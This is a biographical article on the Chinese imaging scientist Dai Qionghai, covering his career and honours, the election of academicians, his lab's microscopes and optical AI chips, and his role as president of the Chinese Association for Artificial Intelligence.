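# Dai Qionghai: imaging scientist, engineering academician and president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence

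## How did Dai Qionghai become a Tsinghua professor and an academician?

Dai Qionghai (戴琼海, born in December 1964) is a Chinese engineer and a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Dai's laboratory builds cameras, microscopes, and chips that compute with light. Dai is president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), the field's national learned society, and became a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet, in 2020.

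### From a steelworks to Tsinghua

Dai entered Shaanxi Normal University, in the northwestern city of Xi'an, in 1983 and graduated in 1987. In a widely repeated version, Dai majored in mathematics, but Tsinghua University's *戴琼海院士*, a Chinese-language CV, lists a bachelor's degree in engineering, as does the Tsinghua-IDG/McGovern Institute for Brain Research's *戴琼海* (2019). The two CVs share whole passages, so they count as one source. The mathematics and engineering accounts are hard to reconcile because Chinese universities grant bachelor's degrees under broad categories, and mathematics normally falls under science. Tsinghua is closer to Dai's personnel file, so "engineering" is the safer word for the degree, but what Dai mostly studied remains uncertain.

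Dai's first job was as an engineer at the Yuejin Steel Works in Xinjiang, in China's far northwest. It is unclear how long Dai stayed, because the Tsinghua CVs list nothing between the 1987 degree and a master's in engineering in 1994. Dai earned both the master's and a doctorate in engineering, awarded in 1996, at Northeastern University in Shenyang (unrelated to the American university of the same name).

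Accounts also differ on when Dai reached Tsinghua. Many biographies have 1999. On an English-language staff page, however, Tsinghua University dates the appointments by month:

- January 1997 to December 1998: postdoctoral researcher, Department of Automation
- January 1999 to December 2004: associate professor, Department of Automation
- January 2005 onwards: professor

Dai arrived at Tsinghua in 1997 on a temporary research post and began the faculty job in 1999, which explains the conflicting dates. "Automation" in a Chinese university means control engineering and the related sensing and signal processing, so an automation department suited someone working on images. Dai became a full professor at 40, eight years after arriving.

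### The titles and prizes

Dai also received the first of a series of national honours in 2005. Some of these go to a person and others to a project, which matters when judging how much credit belongs to Dai alone.

| Date | Honour | Who gives it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | National Science Fund for Distinguished Young Scholars | National Natural Science Foundation of China | A competitive grant to a younger researcher; Dai's project ran from 2006 to 2009 |
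| 2008 | State Technological Invention Award, second class | State Council | Video streaming over converged networks, which carry several kinds of traffic together |
| 2009 | Changjiang Scholar | Ministry of Education | A distinguished professorship for leading academics at Chinese universities |
| 2012 | State Technological Invention Award, first class | State Council | Reconstructing and displaying 3D video |
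| 2016 | State Science and Technology Progress Award, second class | State Council | Stereo vision technology and its industrial use |
| 2017 | National innovation award (全国创新争先奖状) | China Association for Science and Technology, with government ministries | An individual's contribution to science and technology |
| November 2017 | Academician | Chinese Academy of Engineering | Major creative achievement in engineering; a title for life |
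| 2025 | Fellow of the IEEE | IEEE, the international engineering society | 3D content understanding and computational imaging |

Tsinghua University's *戴琼海院士简介*, an official short biography, lists the personal titles of 2005, 2009 and 2017 alongside the three State awards. Of these, only the 2005 grant is puzzling. Tsinghua's English page gives its subject as "Source Coding and Channel Coding", meaning compressing data and protecting it against transmission errors, while the Chinese CV gives it as light fields (records of both where light arrives and from which direction) and stereoscopic video. The English title better fits Dai's papers from 2004 and 2005, which dealt with circuits and fast algorithms for the mathematical transforms used in image compression. The Chinese title looks more like his work of the following decade. It may be a later relabelling, or the project's subject may have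 changed over its four years.

The State awards need some sense of scale. As Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua Wins Numerous State Science and Technology Awards Including Two First Prizes* records, the university took 17 State awards for 2012 alone, the most of any Chinese university, and had accumulated 456 by the end of that year. So a State award is a mark of distinction at Tsinghua without being a rarity. A first prize for invention is another matter. Only two of the 17 were first prizes: the one to Dai and colleagues, and one to the structural engineer Nie Jianguo and colleagues for steel-concrete structures in buildings. (The ceremony took place in the Great Hall of the People on 18 January 2013, though the award carries the year 2012.)

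These prizes go to teams, so the order of names matters. In Tsinghua University's list for 2016, Dai is named first on the stereo vision project, ahead of Wang Haoqian and Suo Jinli, and Tsinghua is the lead institution. The same list includes a higher-ranking, special-class prize for China's fourth-generation mobile phone technology, on which the Tsinghua contributor is named 41st and the university 11th. Dai's first place on a second-class award is arguably better evidence of leadership than a low place on a higher award would be.

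Dai's three State awards were for streaming, 3D video and stereo vision, not for AI as most readers now understand it, meaning systems that learn from data to write, reason or act. In its official biography, Tsinghua describes his main field as "artificial intelligence (stereo vision)" plus computational photography. The older English page lists computational photography, computational imaging, computer vision and 3D video, and doesn't mention AI. The newer label is fair, since computer vision is a long-standing branch of AI, but Dai came to the field from optics and video, and his work in those areas earned him the honours.

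Along with the titles, Dai received research funding. Under the 973 Programme, the science ministry's scheme for basic research, Dai was chief scientist of a project on visual navigation for aircraft approaching in difficult conditions. Dai also led a major instrument project for the National Natural Science Foundation, which paid for a high-resolution computational camera system. According to the Chinese CV, Dai supervised nearly a hundred graduate students and postdoctoral researchers over 20 years. The CV lists 76 granted invention patents in one place and 62 Chinese ones in another. The other 14 may be foreign, or one of the figures may be out of date.

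The IEEE fellowship is the only later honour in the table. ijiwei, a Chinese electronics trade outlet, reported Dai's election with the citation given above, and Laoyaoba, another trade outlet, dates that list of fellows to 2025. The IEEE limits new fellows to 0.1% of its membership each year. Unlike the State awards, the fellowship comes from an international professional body, and Dai received it about seven years after being elected to the Chinese academy.

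### How the academy elects its members

China's two top national scientific academies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, each elect "academicians" (院士). On 27 November 2017 the engineering academy announced its new members, who included Dai, then 52, and three other Tsinghua professors (Zhu, 2017, *Four Tsinghua professors elected to the Chinese Academy of Engineering*). The other three were a materials scientist, a civil engineer and a professor from the university's Changgung hospital.

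Election to the Chinese Academy of Engineering is a long process that consists mostly of existing members judging candidates. Under the academy's *中国工程院院士增选工作实施办法* (2014), elections take place every odd-numbered year. A candidate must be a Chinese citizen with the rank of professor or its equivalent, normally no older than 65, and must have made "major, creative" contributions to engineering. Party and government officials of middle rank or above are, in principle, ineligible. A candidate can meet the contribution standard by producing an important invention or research result with notable practical effect, solving key technical problems in a major engineering project, or founding an important field. Dai's record most obviously fits the first of these, as he has won two State awards for invention and a third State award for a project whose title includes "industrialisation".

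Candidates cannot apply themselves and must choose one of two nomination routes. On the first, a candidate under 65 needs nominations from three academicians, at least two of them from the division (the academy's grouping by discipline) that would elect the candidate. On the second, learned societies submit nominations to the China Association for Science and Technology, where a committee of at least 13 senior experts votes by secret ballot. An employer cannot nominate a candidate, but it must vouch for the accuracy of the file and for the candidate's political conduct, integrity and morals.

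From there the field narrows in stages:

1. In June, specialist groups and then the whole division read the files, discuss them and vote. The survivors number two to three times the seats available.
2. The academy publishes the survivors' names, opens their nomination files to inspection and looks into any complaints.
3. In October the candidates appear in person, present their work and answer questions. Another secret vote cuts the list to 120% of the seats.
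4. The division holds its election. A candidate needs approval from two thirds of the votes, and a seat stays empty if too few candidates reach that mark.
5. All the academy's voting members then vote on the divisions' choices, one candidate per seat, with a simple majority needed.

For a division with ten seats, that means 20 to 30 candidates remain after June and 12 after October, and at most ten are elected. Most of the selection happens inside the division, among people in neighbouring specialities who are likely to know the candidate's work and quite possibly the candidate. The final vote of the full academy has no more candidates than seats, so it works more as a veto than a contest. The academy's governing body, the presidium, confirms the result and files it with the State Council for the record, but the government does not choose who is elected.

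Some of these arrangements were only three years old when Dai stood for election. In June 2014 both academies rewrote their charters so that ministries, local governments, research institutes and universities could no longer nominate candidates, as Sun (2014) reported for the China News Service in *两院修章程立新规 让院士之“钢”用于创新之“刃*. The reason was outside pressure, which Bai Chunli, then president of the sister Chinese Academy of Sciences, described to the state news agency Xinhua in *排除干扰 回归学术 坚守本质* (Wu, 2014). He said that non-academic factors had interfered with elections and that complicated outside influences had affected the academic and honorary character of the academician title.

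The reform appears to have still applied in 2017, when Dai was elected. The Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics' *关于组织提名 2017 年两院院士候选人的通知* (2017), a call for nominations for that year's elections, follows the learned-society route and repeats the 2014 standard for engineering candidates almost word for word. Tsinghua could therefore support Dai's candidacy but not formally launch it, which makes his election somewhat better evidence of his standing among engineers than it would have been under the old system. Lobbying may still have played a part, since the 2014 rules forbid improper campaigning by any institution or individual, which suggests that such campaigning occurred.

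### What the title brings

Academician is the highest academic title the Chinese state has created in engineering, and members normally hold it for life. Under the 2014 charter, the engineering academy should urge a member to give up the title over misconduct that seriously damages its reputation. It should revoke the title for crimes against the national interest or for a loss of scientific integrity that violates the standards of membership.

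The title of academician carries no executive power, but it gives its holder a say in choosing new members. Each academician may nominate up to three candidates per round, reviews those in the same division, and votes in the final ballot. The academies announced their latest results on 21 November 2025, according to Southeast University's *5 SEUers Elected Chinese Academicians* (2025). That was the fourth round since Dai's election. Over a few rounds, the members of a division can greatly influence which kinds of engineering count as first-rate.

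Academicians influence government by advising it. The Chinese Academy of Engineering describes itself as a national think tank as well as an honorary body, and its *中国工程院院士科技咨询工作管理规定* (2025) sets out how its members' advisory work operates. Central government pays for the work from a dedicated fund. The projects include strategic studies, assessments, visits by academicians and academic meetings, and they serve central government, local governments and the ministries that oversee particular industries. The academy classes them as provincial or ministerial level at least, which matters because universities rank research by the seniority of its sponsor. Academicians therefore have an official, funded channel for giving technical advice to policymakers, who remain free to ignore it.

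The informal benefits are harder to measure. Bai's complaint about outside interference is a clue that they exist, since ministries and universities would have had little reason to press their candidates on the academies if the title brought only honour. Dai may have benefited too, as the State Council appointed him a counsellor in July 2020, less than three years after the academy elected him.

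## What has Dai's research produced, and with whom?

Dai's group began with 3D video from ordinary cameras and moved on to microscopes that follow single cells across a mouse's brain. More recently it has built chips that do part of a neural network's arithmetic with light. The cameras and microscopes record more than a flat picture and software works out the rest, whereas in the chips the optics does most of the computing.

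### 3D video

A single photograph shows the direction of each visible point but not its distance. A second camera supplies the distance, because a near object shifts more between two views than a far one. For two parallel cameras the relation is

Z = f × B / d

where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and d the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 20 cm apart, a shift of 50 pixels puts the point 4 m away. Misjudging the shift by one pixel then costs about 8 cm. At 20 m the shift is only 10 pixels, and the same slip costs about 2 m.

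Hence the usual studio arrangement, a ring of cameras close to the subject. The standard method has four steps:

1. Calibrate the cameras, so that the software knows where each one stands and points.
2. Match the same surface points across neighbouring views and compute a distance for each, which gives one "depth map" per camera.
3. Merge the depth maps into a single surface, discarding points on which the cameras disagree.
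4. Repeat for every frame, and track the surface so that a point on an elbow stays on the elbow.

Dai's papers from around the time of the 2012 State award for 3D video address the weak points of this process. Tsinghua University's *DAI Qionghai* lists a 2013 method for capturing the movements of several people at once without markers on their bodies. The hard part is deciding which pixels belong to which person. The university's Chinese-language CV adds papers on merging noisy depth maps and on reconstructing fast motion with slow cameras. Liu Yebin co-wrote much of this work, as did the computer graphics researchers Christian Theobalt and Hans-Peter Seidel in Germany. Dai also wrote a paper with the American video engineer Alan Bovik on converting ordinary 2D video to 3D.

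The 973 Programme grant for aircraft navigation dates from the same period, and landing an aircraft by camera also depends on recovering distance from images. The CV lists two further grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, one for international work on computational photography and one for analysing media data.

### RUSH and the limits of a lens

The detail a microscope lens can pass is limited by its space–bandwidth product, roughly the number of separate spots it can distinguish across its whole view. With a given number of spots, a designer can show either a small area finely or a large area coarsely. This trade-off is a problem for brain researchers, because single cells are about a hundredth of a millimetre across but the circuits they form span centimetres.

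In *Video-rate imaging of biological dynamics at centimetre scale and micrometre resolution* (2019), Fan, Suo and colleagues tackled this with a bigger lens system and more cameras. Their microscope, RUSH ("real-time, ultra-large-scale, high-resolution"), magnifies the flat sample onto a large curved image surface, and several flat sensors each record a patch of the image. Letting the image curve makes the lens easier to design, because it is hard to keep a wide image both sharp and flat.

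RUSH covers 10 × 12 mm at a resolution of about 1.2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), so each frame contains roughly 83 million distinguishable spots. It records 5.1 billion pixels a second. Physics World (2019) reported that it could track individual blood cells "throughout the entire brains of living mice". "Across" would be more accurate than "throughout", because RUSH takes a flat image and cannot separate layers at different depths.

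The group's own review, *Intravital mesoscale optical imaging*, traces RUSH to 2013, when the lab took on the national instrument project. The best-known paper from that grant appeared about six years later.

### Correcting distortion in software

The group turned to light-field imaging to add depth. A light-field camera has a grid of tiny lenses just in front of its sensor. Each lens spreads the light it receives over a block of pixels according to the direction the light came from. A single sensor can therefore record many slightly different views of the same scene, much as the studio ring of cameras does.

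Recording the direction of light reduces sharpness. *An integrated imaging sensor for aberration-corrected 3D photography* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes a sensor in which each tiny lens covers 15 × 15 pixels and so records 225 directions. A 48-megapixel chip then samples only about 211,000 positions in each view. To increase that number, a motorised stage moves the lens grid through a 5 × 5 pattern of steps smaller than one lens, and software interleaves the 25 exposures, giving about 5.3 million positions per view. Further processing combines the views to recover still finer detail.

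Having the directions separate also makes it possible to undo distortion after the picture has been taken, a technique the group calls digital adaptive optics. A poor lens, turbulent air or living tissue bends light, so rays from one point land in different places. An ordinary sensor adds them together, and the result is a blur that software can only partly reverse. The light-field method works differently:

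1. Software sorts the pixels by direction into separate views.
2. It measures how far the same detail has moved sideways between views. The movement is proportional to the local slope of the distortion.
3. Adding up the slopes gives the shape of the distortion.
4. The software uses that shape to realign the views and combine them into one sharp image.

Astronomers have long made similar corrections with mirrors that change shape many times a second. But a mirror applies one correction at a time, and on a ground-based telescope it sharpens a patch only about 40 arcseconds wide (the full Moon is about 1,800). Software can correct each part of the picture differently, and on an 80-cm telescope pointed at the Moon, Wu and colleagues used it to correct a field more than 1,000 arcseconds across.

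They also put the sensor behind a 3D-printed plastic lens that cost less than a dollar. To match the result, an ordinary sensor needed a Canon lens that cost 1,000 times more. In a third test, the sensor mapped the heights of parts on a circuit board from images taken within a second, while a commercial instrument took half an hour. The prototype recorded only in greyscale, and visible seams remained in the image when the team covered the lens with plastic wrap. It also shifted much of the cost from glass to computing.

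The microscope version came first, in a 2021 paper in the journal *Cell*. It shifted the image with small moving mirrors instead of shifting the lenses with a stage. According to Tsinghua University, it resolved 220 nanometres sideways and 400 in depth, in a volume of 225 × 225 × 16 micrometres. Biologists may find its reduced light damage more useful than its resolution. Fluorescence microscopes shine light on dyed cells, and too much light damages them. Because this microscope uses light from the whole illuminated volume, the team could cut that damage about a thousandfold and film living mice for hours instead of minutes.

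The collaborating biologist was Yu Li of Tsinghua's School of Life Sciences, whose laboratory had discovered the migrasome, a small structure that moving cells leave behind. With the new microscope, the two teams watched immune cells shed migrasomes in the livers of living mice. Yu suggested that cells use migrasomes to signal to one another at a distance, but the films alone do not establish that.

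### RUSH3D and its successors

*Long-term mesoscale imaging of 3D intercellular dynamics across a mammalian organ* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RUSH3D, which combines the wide view of RUSH with the scanning light field. It images a volume of 8 × 6 × 0.4 mm 20 times a second. *China's top 10 breakthroughs in science and technology in 2024* gives its resolution as 2.6 micrometres sideways and 6 in depth, which is coarser than that of RUSH but fine enough for single cells. The same list gives its size and cost as about a tenth of those of earlier systems.

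A volume that size contains some 470 million distinguishable points, but the microscope has only one 48-megapixel camera. *Mesoscale Recovery of Microglial and Neuronal Dynamics After Craniotomy Across Wide Cortex*, a study that used RUSH3D on mice recovering from skull surgery, describes a sliding window that partly makes up the difference. Each volume draws on several consecutive exposures and shares most of them with neighbouring volumes. The 20 volumes a second are therefore not 20 independent measurements, and very fast events could smear.

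Dai told CGTN (2024), China's state English-language broadcaster, that RUSH3D is "akin to using 100 microscopes simultaneously". The comparison is about right for area, since a hundredth of RUSH3D's view is roughly 0.7 mm on a side, close to what a camera records through a common 20× lens. The team filmed the mouse cortex responding to stimulation of several senses over successive days. Tsinghua University reported that the team also watched immune cells enter the brain after an injury without removing the skull, which would itself have caused damage. Recordings on this scale are too large to inspect by eye, so a companion program, DeepWonder, automatically picks out the signals of thousands of cells. The lab has long described such data as "a bridge between brain science and artificial intelligence".

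Newer instruments extend the design in different directions:

- **RUSH-mini** weighs less than three grams, so a mouse can carry it while moving freely, according to Tsinghua University's *Intravital Mesoscopy*.
- **A confocal version**, from 2025, physically blocks out-of-focus light that RUSH3D had to remove in software.
- **RUSH3D-HR** combines that confocal design with a stronger objective lens, to show structures inside cells across a millimetre-scale view. Dai and Wu Jiamin developed it with Wang Wei, a neurologist at Tongji Hospital in Wuhan, and Tsinghua University gives the effects of acupuncture on the immune system as one of its intended subjects.

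The group has begun to project light fields as well as record them, in a form of holographic 3D printing that makes an object in less than a second.

### How light does a neural network's sums

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplication and addition. Each output is a weighted sum, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where the x values are inputs and the w values are weights set by training. An electronic chip does these steps one after another or in large batches, and uses much of its energy moving numbers to and from memory.

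Light can compute a weighted sum as it travels. Suppose the inputs are the brightnesses of points in an image. A glass mask etched to different depths delays the light by different amounts at different spots. Beyond the mask, the waves spread and overlap, reinforcing each other in some places and cancelling in others. The light reaching any one point is therefore a weighted sum of the light from all the inputs, with the weights set by the etching.

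A different design guides light through channels on a chip and uses interferometers, devices that split a beam and recombine it. Each does a calculation with two inputs and two outputs, and a mesh of them can do a much larger one. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence* that interferometers take up a lot of room and that keeping them tuned uses power.

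Light is also hard to store and bad at the "non-linear" steps a network needs between its sums. Without those steps, many layers would be equivalent to one. Most optical systems use electronics for both jobs, but converting the signals into digital numbers can use more energy than the optics saved.

### The chip "3,000 times faster" than Nvidia's

Chen, Nazhamaiti and colleagues (2023), in *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks*, avoided most of that conversion. Their chip, ACCEL, passes the light of an image through etched masks onto 1,024 light detectors, which turn it into electric currents. A stored weight of +1 or −1 determines which of two wires each detector connects to. The currents add up on the wires by themselves, and the voltage difference between the wires is the score for one possible answer. The chip repeats this for each answer, and a comparator picks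 the highest score.

Tsinghua University's *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* (2024) reports that the chip was more than 3,000 times as fast and four million times as energy-efficient as high-performance graphics processors (GPUs). Both figures come from one test, which involved sorting pictures into sorrel horses, ambulances and wardrobes. The chip was compared with an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip from 2020, running conventional networks at the same 82% accuracy.

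| What is compared | ACCEL | A100 | ACCEL's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured time per picture | 72 nanoseconds | 0.26 milliseconds | About 3,600 times |
| Measured energy per picture | 4.38 nanojoules | 18.5 millijoules | About 4.2 million times |
| Useful operations per second, with the A100 at its rated peak | 301 trillion | 156 trillion | About 2 times |

The last row of the table explains the first. Chen and colleagues estimated that a small conventional network needs about 22 million operations to match ACCEL's accuracy. An A100 GPU running at its rated peak would finish those in about 0.14 microseconds, but it took nearly 2,000 times as long, so almost all of the measured time was overhead or idle hardware. GPUs are built to process many images together, and the test supplied the images one at a time.

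Chen and colleagues defend that choice by saying that a self-driving car can't wait to collect a batch of images. That's fair for a car's camera, and the 3,600 is a real measurement for such a task, but it isn't a general ratio of computing power. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI Analog Chip Claimed To Be 3.7X Faster Than Nvidia's A100* (2023) gives a far smaller number, which is about equal to ACCEL's headline 4.6 quadrillion operations a second divided by the A100's highest rated speed.

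Press accounts differ in how much of this they kept. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, limited the claim to vision tasks at equal accuracy. *Chinese scientists create chip that can perform AI task 3,000 times faster*, a press report reposted by Tsinghua University, treated the 4.6 quadrillion operations as 3,000 times the A100's speed, which confuses two different measurements. It did add that the chip cannot run varied programs as a phone's processor can.

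None of this carries over to large language models, for several reasons:

- **Size.** In the test, ACCEL's electronic part held 3,072 weights, and its two masks held 320,000 etched spots. Language models have billions of weights.
- **Outputs.** ACCEL can choose among at most 16 answers. A language model chooses each word or word fragment from tens of thousands.
- **Fixed optics.** Etched glass cannot change from one input to the next. Language models constantly multiply one set of freshly computed numbers by another, as when they compare each word with the words before it.
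- **Input.** A scene reaches ACCEL as light already, so the chip saves the cost of digitising it. Text has to be turned into light first.

The A100 was already three years old at the time, and the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. ACCEL's more lasting result is probably that a chip made with a cheap, decades-old process could do useful vision work on very little power.

### Taichi and optical training

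The next two chips were attempts to get past the limits on size and flexibility. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) presented the first, Taichi, in *Large-scale photonic chiplet Taichi empowers 160-TOPS/W artificial general intelligence*. It combines fixed optics, which pack in many operations, with interferometers that can be retuned. Errors build up as light passes through successive layers, so Taichi gives each category a binary code and splits the task into smaller ones spread across many shallow networks. In principle, 11 yes-or-no answers are enough to tell 1,623 categories apart, since 2¹¹ is 2,048.

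The team tested Taichi on exactly that many kinds of handwritten character and got 92% right. Tsinghua University's *Large-scale photonic chiplet Taichi empowers 160-TOPS/W artificial general intelligence* (2024) reports that it scored 88% on 100 categories of photograph. This was a large step, since earlier photonic chips had managed around ten categories. Taichi also composed short pieces of music and generated pictures in a painter's style, but the "general intelligence" in the paper's title is an aspiration.

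Its efficiency figure, 160 trillion operations per second per watt, is also ambiguous. Tsinghua described it as "on-chip" in May 2024, but as "system-level" in its August account of the follow-up work. A system-level figure would normally include lasers and supporting electronics, which can use more power than the optical chip.

The follow-up, *Fully forward mode training for optical neural networks* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), describes a way to train optical networks on the hardware itself. A neural network learns by measuring its error and sending it backwards through the layers to find out how each weight should change. Researchers had mostly done this for optical networks in computer simulations, and the trained weights then worked badly on real hardware, which never quite matches the simulation. In a suitably symmetrical optical system, light travelling backwards behaves like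 light travelling forwards, so the team could send first the data and then the error through the same hardware in the same direction. They measured both and computed the weight changes from those measurements, which included the effects of the hardware's flaws.

An eight-layer optical network trained in simulation classified 59% of clothing pictures correctly on the real hardware. When trained by the new method, it classified 92.5% correctly, close to the theoretical 96%. On a harder task, sorting everyday photographs into four categories, a four-layer network reached only about 60%, where guessing would score 25%. Tsinghua University's *Fully forward mode training for optical neural networks* (2024) presents the system, called Taichi-II, as a future basis for training large AI models. But the networks in the experiments had millions of parameters, about a thousandth of what even a small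 language model has today.

### Who did the work

In these fields, a paper's first authors usually do most of the hands-on work, and the last author usually leads the group. Corresponding authors are responsible for the paper and often share the leadership.

| Work | First author or authors | Last author | Other senior collaborators |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUSH, 2019 | Fan Jingtao | Dai | Zheng Zhenrong |
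| Live-tissue microscope, 2021 | Wu Jiamin, Lu Zhi, Jiang Dong | Dai | Yu Li, Fan Jingtao |
| Imaging sensor, 2022 | Wu Jiamin | Dai | Fang Lu |
| ACCEL, 2023 | Chen Yitong, Maimaiti Nazhamaiti, Xu Han | Dai | Fang Lu, Qiao Fei, Wu Jiamin |
| Taichi, 2024 | Xu Zhihao | Fang Lu | Dai |
| Optical training, 2024 | Xue Zhiwei, Zhou Tiankuang | Fang Lu | Dai |
| RUSH3D, 2024 | Zhang Yuanlong | Dai | Guo Zengcai, Wu Jiamin |

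Wu Jiamin was a postdoctoral researcher when the 2021 paper came out and an assistant professor in Dai's department by 2023. Wu is the only person listed near the front of both the microscopy and the chip papers. Fang Lu, of the Department of Electronic Engineering, is listed last on both 2024 chip papers, and Fang's department is the lead institution on the training paper. That suggests Fang was at least an equal leader of this work, although news reports often call the chips Dai's. Tsinghua also credited the imaging sensor paper to the team of Fang and Wu when the paper won a prize at an international science congress in 2023.

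## Which posts does Dai hold, and what authority do they carry?

As of December 2026, Dai was president of CAAI and dean of Tsinghua's School of Information Science and Technology, and probably also director of two research centres at the university. Dai became a State Council counsellor in 2020 and may no longer hold that post. Dai can help run a university, influence a learned society's priorities and give advice, but none of these posts carries the power to make or enforce rules on AI. In China, that power belongs to the legislature and to government bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

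### The CAAI presidency

CAAI, founded in 1981, describes itself as the only national-level society for "intelligent science and technology" in the 2018 rules for its main prize (*吴文俊人工智能科学技术奖励条例*). This claim reflects its official standing more than its reach, because the larger China Computer Federation also runs AI conferences and committees.

The China Association for Science and Technology supervises CAAI and screens the academy candidates that learned societies put forward. Its 2019 general rules for national societies, *中国科学技术协会全国学会组织通则*, require them to serve scientists and engineers, innovation, public understanding of science, and decision-making by the Party and government. The societies must also uphold the Party's central leadership and build up their own Party organisations. A CAAI president can therefore press for more research money or better training, but would have little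 room to campaign against national AI policy.

In societies of this kind a congress of members elects a council, and the council elects the president. A term lasts at most five years and presidents normally serve no more than two. Dai's election date is unclear, but Dai was in office by 25 July 2020, when Tsinghua University reported that Dai had opened a CAAI conference in Hangzhou as its president. Dai was still president on 5 December 2026, according to the news site Dazhong Net's *智聚天府 创启新程* (2026). That is nearly six and a half years, so Dai is probably in a second term, which would end by 2030 under the usual limit. The previous president, Li Deyi, is now honorary president. (English-language sources vary between "president" and "chairman", as in China Daily's *Experts sharpen focus on new frontiers of AI* (2025), but there is only one post.)

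CAAI has two ranks above ordinary member: senior members and a small group of 会士, roughly "fellows". Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *SJTU Professor Yang Xiaokang Elected Member* (2022) describes how CAAI chose 13 fellows that year. Existing fellows made nominations, one committee reviewed them, an expert committee discussed them, and the names were published after a vote. Peers choose the fellows, as they do at the national academies, so the president may well have a say but can't award the title alone.

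### What CAAI does

The society's most visible work is its conferences, where Dai usually speaks.

| Conference | Date and place | Partner or local organiser | Dai's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Artificial Intelligence Technology Conference | July 2020, Hangzhou | Yuhang District government | Opening speech and keynote |
| China Intelligent Industry Summit | September 2026, Shenzhen | None named | Speech |
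| Asian Conference on Artificial Intelligence Technology | Planned for 30 October to 1 November 2026, Chongqing | IEEE Computational Intelligence Society; Chongqing University of Technology | Co-chair, with Cesare Alippi of the Polytechnic University of Milan |
| China Conference on Artificial Intelligence | 5–6 December 2026, Chengdu | University of Electronic Science and Technology of China | Opening speech and keynote |

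The Chongqing details come from the call for papers, *ACAIT2026丨第十届亚洲人工智能技术大会征稿通知*, on the portal NetEase. *2026中国人工智能大会（CCAI2026）举办* (2026), in the newspaper 新闻晨报, announced that the Chengdu meeting would have more than 30 specialist forums, with the safety of large models among the themes, and an exhibition by nearly 40 companies, universities and institutes. More than a thousand people attended. Zhao Chunjiang, a CAAI vice-president, chaired the meeting, so even the society's flagship event is not under Dai's sole control.

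CAAI also used the Chengdu opening to release several things that reach further than the speeches:

- **A list of recommended journals and conferences.** Chinese universities often judge researchers by where they publish, so a list like this can affect promotions. It has a strong competitor in the China Computer Federation's list, which computer scientists have used for years.
- **"Ten problems in AI" for 2027.** CAAI intends these to guide research over the coming year. It doesn't control the main public research budgets, so researchers can ignore them.
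- **Appraisals of finished technologies.** CAAI presented representative cases from this service, in which experts assess a completed piece of work. A good appraisal can help a team that is applying for a prize or looking for customers.
- **A partnership with the industry ministry's centre for small and medium-sized businesses.** Dazhong Net quotes the centre's head, Weng Qiwen, offering to work with CAAI on training, technical standards and matching AI developers with firms that might use their products.

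The Wu Wenjun AI Science and Technology Award is named after a mathematician who was CAAI's honorary president. Under the 2018 rules, a dedicated office runs the prize with guidance from the national office for science awards, and company donations help fund it. This arrangement predates the first record of Dai as president. The donations create a risk of conflicts of interest, since AI companies might both fund the prize and want to win it.

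Dai has a more direct editorial role at the Chinese academic journal *Journal of Intelligent Systems*. Harbin Engineering University's *Leading Experts Collaborate to Elevate the Journal of Intelligent Systems* (2025) names Dai as editor-in-chief and Zhao as a deputy. Two more CAAI vice-presidents, Ma Huadong and Hu Dewen, attended the same editorial meeting. An editor-in-chief can normally influence what a journal accepts, and a few of the people involved with this journal also lead CAAI, which recommends journals to the field.

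These posts give Dai a good deal of soft power, most of which he shares with others. A CAAI president can bring officials, university heads and companies together and help decide what they discuss, but can't license a model or order a company to change one.

### The AI ethics committee

CAAI's ethics committee is the clearest example of the society's role in AI governance. The committee held an annual forum on AI ethics with the Berggruen Research Center at Peking University. The Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance* describes the third forum at length. That forum took place in Hangzhou and online on 6 June, apparently in 2021, as part of the same conference series that Dai had opened the year before.

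Yao Xin, a computer scientist at the Southern University of Science and Technology, spoke about fairness. Of 101 sets of AI guidelines issued around the world between 2010 and 2020, 86 listed transparency as a keyword and 82 listed justice and fairness. This agreement does little to settle how to make a system fair, because technical measures of fairness can conflict with accuracy and with one another. For example, a hiring program often cannot both select men and women at equal rates and make mistakes about each group at equally low rates.

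The legal scholar Xu Ke described three steps by which an algorithm influences people. It builds a profile of a person, uses the profile to choose what that person sees, and then makes decisions about the person without human involvement. Xu matched each step to safeguards in China's Personal Information Protection Law, such as consent to profiling, a way to switch off personalised recommendations, and a right to an explanation and to human intervention. This was a fairly concrete contribution, but Xu was explaining a law that other people were writing, which the national legislature passed in August 2021.

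Other speakers disagreed about how far companies can be trusted with ethics. Liu Xiao of McGill University cited Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru as a reason for public doubt. Cao Jianfeng of the Tencent Research Institute described the ethics teams and tools companies had set up, and argued that publishing source code would invite cyberattacks without helping the public understand an algorithm. Cao may be right, though Tencent, a large technology company, has an interest in the answer.

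Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China who led the ethics committee in its early years, made the most ambitious argument. Chen held that AI research is usually neutral in its values while AI products are not, so regulators should treat the two differently. Chen also thought that rules on fairness and data security would solve only the simple problems, and that the deeper problem is that commercial innovation neglects unprofitable needs, such as care for the elderly. The weak point in this argument is that research and products are hard to separate when a laboratory can put a newly trained model online the same day.

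The committee's known output is discussion, and the forum had no power to bind anyone. Dai headed the parent society at the time, but that doesn't show that Dai chose the speakers, shared their views or did any of the committee's work. The forum is evidence that CAAI gave AI ethics a regular place under Dai's presidency, but it provides almost no evidence of what Dai thinks about ethics.

### Counsellor to the State Council

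On 19 August 2020, Premier Li Keqiang handed certificates to Dai and ten other new State Council counsellors (参事). A counsellor is an adviser, but the title is easy to confuse with state councillor (国务委员), one of the most senior posts in the Chinese government, ranking with the vice-premiers. A state councillor, Xiao Jie, announced the appointments at the ceremony, according to the State Council's *Premier issues certificates to new counselors and researchers* (2020).

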